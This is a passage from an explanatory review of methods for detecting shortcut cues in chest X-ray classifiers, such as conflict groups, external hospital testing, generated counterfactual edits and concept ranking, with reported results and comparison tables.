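More training data raised the scores but narrowed the gap only a little. On CheXpert, the difference between the top and bottom rows was 0.104 with 4,000 images and 0.080 with 24,000. The researchers also mention preliminary results in mammography, where performance fell similarly with the text stating the view as the shortcut.

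The test sets lack patients with a drain but no pneumothorax, who would show whether a drain can cause a false alarm. In *DeCoDEx*, Fathi, Kumar and colleagues (2024) measured all four combinations of pleural effusion and support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. They chose CheXpert images so that devices appeared in 90 per cent of those with effusion and 10 per cent of the healthy ones. Their classifier correctly identified 92.7 per cent of effusions with a device but only 75.2 per cent of those without. For healthy images, the figures were 84.9 per cent with a device and 87.0 per cent without. Missed diagnoses were therefore a bigger problem than false alarms.

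These comparisons involve different patients, so the cue may not explain the whole gap.

Grouping images by hospital can expose cues that a tester couldn't cut out of an image. The tester compares ill patients from the hospital where the disease is rare with healthy patients from the hospital where it is common. On this conflicting set, the texture-only classifier would have an AUROC of 0, because it gives every healthy patient's image a higher score than every ill patient's.

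This check only works if someone has recorded the cue. The image file often includes the hospital and scanner, but the chest drains in CheXpert had to be labelled by eye. Two data science students with no medical imaging experience went through X-rays until they had found 300 with drains.

### Testing at a new hospital

Testing a classifier at a new hospital changes the markers, scanners, patients and often the labelling rules at once. It can therefore expose reliance on cues that nobody suspected, as long as those cues don't also predict the disease there.

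Sourget and colleagues tested their PadChest networks on 22,004 NIH images. For effusion, networks trained on full images had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for networks trained with the rectangle hidden. This suggests that many of the cues in the borders did not carry over to the NIH images. But the NIH images were complete, and the networks with the lower score had not been trained on any complete images. Networks trained on only the outline of the lungs scored even lower, at 0.53, so the difference between what was visible in training and in testing probably explains part of the drop.

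DeGrave and colleagues warned that some shortcuts also work at other hospitals, and the drain results are an example. The gap between patients with and without drains was larger at NIH than in CheXpert. A developer who tested only NIH patients with drains would have found an AUROC of 0.811, almost the same as the 0.810 for the mixed CheXpert set, and might have concluded that the network worked equally well at both hospitals.

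### Adding a disease to a normal X-ray

A classifier can use one disease as a shortcut for detecting another. Very ill patients often have several findings, so a network may raise its estimate of pneumonia because the heart is enlarged. No marker test can detect this. Comparing groups of patients is also difficult, because the findings often occur together. Comparing each patient's X-ray with a generated edit of the same X-ray avoids that difficulty.

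RoentMod makes such edits by compressing a real X-ray into a smaller representation, adding random noise, and then removing the noise in steps, guided by a prompt such as "right upper lobe mass". It removes the noise with a component of RoentGen, a model trained on MIMIC-CXR to generate X-rays from text. Adding more noise lets the result differ more from the original. If there is too little noise, the mass may not appear, and if there is too much, the image may no longer look like the same patient.

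For *RoentMod*, the researchers added each of eight findings separately to 100 normal X-rays, and two readers each checked half of the 800 edited images without knowing the prompts. The readers judged about 93 per cent realistic. Six findings appeared in 89 to 99 per cent of the images meant to show them. Emphysema appeared in only 76 per cent and lung nodules in only 70 per cent, so the researchers dropped both. The readers had seen no real images for comparison, a limitation noted in the 2025 preprint. The 2026 journal version added a second study that mixed edited and real X-rays, and the readers judged about 97 per cent of the edited ones realistic.

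The researchers then added each of the six remaining findings to normal X-rays and ran four existing models on the original and edited images. Two came from the TorchXRayVision library, one trained only on NIH images and one on several collections. The other two, ELIXR-B and Ark+, were foundation models, large models meant to be adapted to many tasks. To compare the models, the researchers converted each prediction to its percentile rank among that model's predictions for the whole collection.

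Adding one finding changed the predictions for all the others in every model. ELIXR-B was among the most affected, and its predictions for pneumonia and edema rose by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+ was the least affected overall, but an added lung mass still raised its other predictions by 20 to 58 points. The TorchXRayVision model trained on several collections reacted strongly to an added mass, effusion, enlarged heart or edema, and the one trained only on NIH images reacted less.

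Percentile ranks can make a small change look large, especially for rare findings. Suppose a model gives almost every patient a hernia probability between 0.001 and 0.003 (invented numbers). A rise from 0.001 to 0.002 could raise an image's rank by 50 percentile points, although no doctor would act on either value. The ranks show that the models respond to the wrong finding, but they don't show how many diagnoses would change.

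### What training on edited images changed

To correct the problem, the researchers trained a new network on 65,315 real NIH images and 136,000 synthetic ones. They compared it with the TorchXRayVision model trained only on real NIH images. Each cell below lists the TorchXRayVision model's AUROC first and the new network's second.

| Finding | NIH | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
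| Enlarged heart | 0.907, 0.950 | 0.756, 0.809 | 0.734, 0.798 | 0.890, 0.907 |
| Edema | 0.766, 0.901 | 0.682, 0.760 | 0.702, 0.762 | 0.762, 0.796 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.862, 0.909 | 0.813, 0.881 | 0.822, 0.851 | 0.832, 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678, 0.746 | 0.521, 0.541 | 0.525, 0.549 | 0.664, 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820, 0.922 | 0.660, 0.881 | Not recorded | 0.784, 0.898 |
| Mass | 0.810, 0.854 | 0.617, 0.606 | 0.565, 0.578 | 0.841, 0.833 |

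The new network did better in 21 of the 23 comparisons, but fewer shortcuts may not be the only reason. The generator had learned from MIMIC-CXR, so its images gave the new network indirect access to a second hospital's data. Different teams also built the two networks and trained them differently. A fairer comparison would add the same number of synthetic images without the edits that separate one finding from another.

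When the researchers repeated the test with added findings, most of the unwanted changes disappeared. The new network still raised its estimate of pneumonia too much when they added a mass, and of an enlarged heart when they added edema. It also tended to underestimate other findings when one was already present, probably because each edit had added only one. The same generator produced the training images and the test edits, so this result has the same weakness as testing a marker fix with the L marker used to make it.

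### When the generator has shortcuts of its own

The main objection to generated edits is that the generator learned from real X-rays, where some findings, views and devices tend to appear together. When it adds a mass, it may also enlarge the heart. A classifier that then raises its estimated probability of an enlarged heart is correct, but the test would count this as a shortcut. In *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026) point to a related danger in training, where synthetic images that reproduce or strengthen a biased link can pass it on to the next model.

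RoentMod's own results confirm this concern. The readers saw an enlarged heart in 92 per cent of the images meant to show edema and in 35 to 50 per cent of those meant to show each of the other findings. Edema often accompanies heart disease, which could explain the first figure, but not the enlarged hearts in images meant to show a hernia. Before testing the classifiers, the researchers removed images that looked unrealistic or had an unexpected finding outside the original eight. An enlarged heart was one of the eight, so images with an unrequested one stayed in.

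The researchers reported medians, which limits how much unrequested enlarged hearts can affect the results. If 40 per cent of the edited images have an enlarged heart and a classifier responds only to those, its output doesn't change for most images, and the median change stays near zero. So unrequested enlarged hearts probably can't explain all of the large changes, except after edits for edema. But the researchers warn that edits may also contain changes too subtle for a reader to see, and a classifier might respond to them.

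For training, they handled the problem by adjusting the labels. An image edited to enlarge the heart got an edema label of 0.46 instead of 0, because the readers had seen edema in 46% of such images. For testing, a negative control would help. The tester could run a normal X-ray through the generator with a prompt for normal lungs, then subtract any change in the prediction from the change seen with the real edit.

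### Keeping the edit in one place

Another way to address the objection is to restrict where the generator can make changes. RadEdit, an editing tool for chest X-rays, takes a text prompt and two masks, one for the area to change and one for the area to preserve. To add fluid at the base of a lung, for instance, the user would mark that area for editing and the heart as an area to preserve.

*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* compared RadEdit with SDXL, a generator that received only a text prompt. The researchers changed the effusion status of NIH images, then used separate classifiers to check the results:

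| | RadEdit with a mask | SDXL with text only |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion status changed as intended | 56.6% | 77.6% |
| View preserved | 99.5% | 74.8% |
| Patient's apparent sex preserved | 97.2% | 68.0% |

The mask greatly reduced unwanted changes, but the intended change succeeded less often. A tester who used these edits without checking them could mistake a failed edit for a classifier that ignores effusion. Masks also take work to make. *RoentMod* notes that RadEdit needs a marked area for every image. Masks help little with changes to the view or the patient's apparent age, which affect the whole X-ray.

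For such changes, the 2026 study introduces RadCF, a generator that takes recorded attributes, such as view, age and sex, instead of a written prompt. The user changes one attribute and holds the others fixed. To test whether this could reveal a shortcut, the researchers trained ten effusion classifiers on data with increasingly strong links between view and effusion. Changing the view of the test images flipped 11 per cent of predictions when there was no link and 47 per cent when the link was strongest. The AUROC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the growing reliance on view.

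RadCF's edits have side effects too. After RadCF changed the view, a separate classifier agreed with the original effusion label for 72.6 per cent of images, compared with 82.7 per cent after it changed the age. Changing the view seems to have altered the signs of effusion in some images, which could account for some of the flips. But this error should affect all ten classifiers about equally, so it can't easily explain the rise in the flip rate from 11 to 47 per cent. Adding view-changed images to the training data kept the flip rate low at every strength of the link, while repeating images of the rarer combinations did not.

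What should stay fixed in an edit depends on cause and effect. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish three approaches:

- A deterministic edit changes the chosen attribute and keeps all the others as they were.
- An undirected edit also changes whatever tends to go with the chosen attribute in the data.
- A causal edit changes only the attributes that the chosen one affects.

Suppose patients with a large effusion are often too ill to stand and so get an AP image. An undirected edit from PA to AP could then add an effusion, because effusions and AP views occur together in the data, and this would make a test of reliance on view misleading. A causal edit would not add one, since changing the view doesn't make anyone ill. However, the causal approach requires a correct diagram of causes, and RadCF can hold fixed only the attributes that its users have recorded.

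### Steering an edit away from a known artefact

A generator can alter an X-ray until the classifier changes its answer, but if the classifier relies on an artefact, the easiest change is often to add or remove that artefact. When the tester knows which artefact might interfere, DeCoDEx, a method from Fathi and colleagues, can help prevent this by adding a detector trained to recognise it. At each step, the classifier's output pushes the image towards the other diagnosis, while the detector's output keeps the artefact as it was.

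The researchers added a black dot to the centre of X-rays, mostly those with effusion. Only 26 per cent of the images generated without the detector matched the original in having or lacking the dot, compared with 98 per cent of those generated with it. With the detector, the generator changed the area around the lungs instead of the dot.

For finding shortcuts, though, the version without the detector is more useful. It changed the diagnosis by removing the dot, which showed what the classifier relied on, much as the CycleGAN of DeGrave and colleagues drew attention to markers. The detector is more useful when a developer wants images for retraining. Adding 200 DeCoDEx images to the training data raised accuracy from 8 to 53.1 per cent on healthy patients with a dot, but only from 2.2 to 12.1 per cent on patients with effusion and no dot. For real support devices, the gains in the corresponding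 groups were about one percentage point each, so the method has yet to show much benefit beyond the planted dot.

### Searching thousands of possible cues

Masks and detectors both require someone to name the cue first. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, offer a way to search for cues that nobody has listed. They start with a set of images and about 20,000 common English words, plus some medical terms. A CLIP model scores how well each word matches each image. For each word, the method then finds the direction in the tested model's internal activity that goes with a higher score, and measures how fast the output changes in that direction:

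importance of a concept = average of (g · v) over all images

Here v is the direction for the concept and g is the gradient, as in the sensitivity score that Pahde and colleagues calculated for brightness. Repeating this for thousands of concepts takes about 60 to 90 seconds on one graphics card.

A simpler method looks for concepts that tend to appear in images with high predictions. But if pneumonia patients at the tester's hospital usually have a certain marker, that method would attribute the predictions to the marker even if the model used only the lungs. Janizek and colleagues compared the two methods on simple drawn shapes, using a feature that counted against the label in training but accompanied it in the test images. Their method got the direction of the feature's effect right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the simpler one.

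They also applied the method to CheXpert, using the model OpenFlamingo-4B to distinguish normal from abnormal X-rays. One of the top concepts was "wiring", and the images that matched it best showed pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. Nobody had to specify devices in advance, but a person had to look at the images to work out what "wiring" meant. In photographs of skin, the concepts "tattoo" and "purpura" referred to the ink that dermatologists use to mark a lesion before a biopsy.

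The method may be poor at finding hospital tokens. In the tests with drawn shapes, it failed on left versus right and top versus bottom, so it might miss a cue that depends on which corner of the image it is in. There is also no common English word for the difference between the letter L on two hospitals' markers. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which vendors usually don't provide for commercial models.

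A concept's high rank is best treated as a reason to run an insertion test. Janizek and colleagues did this for the skin images by adding purple dots to pictures of plain skin, and confirmed that the dots affected the model's predictions as the ranking had suggested. The equivalent test for "wiring" would add or remove a wire in the same X-ray and measure the change in log odds.

### Comparing the checks

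The table shows which kinds of reliance each check can reveal. Its entries apply when the tester averages over all patients, except when comparing conflict groups. With any of the checks, splitting the results by age, sex or ward would help the tester find an effect in a rare subgroup.

| Check | Unsuspected cue | Diffuse cue | Redundant or combined cues | Rare subgroup | Can identify the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
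| Marker insertion or swap | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Hiding the lungs | Yes, outside the hidden area | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Conflict groups | No | If recorded | If recorded | If recorded | Partly |
| New hospital | Yes, unless it works there too | Yes, unless it works there too | Yes, unless they work there too | No | No |
| Generated edits | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes, if nothing else changes |
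| Concept ranking | Yes | Partly | Not tested | No | Partly |
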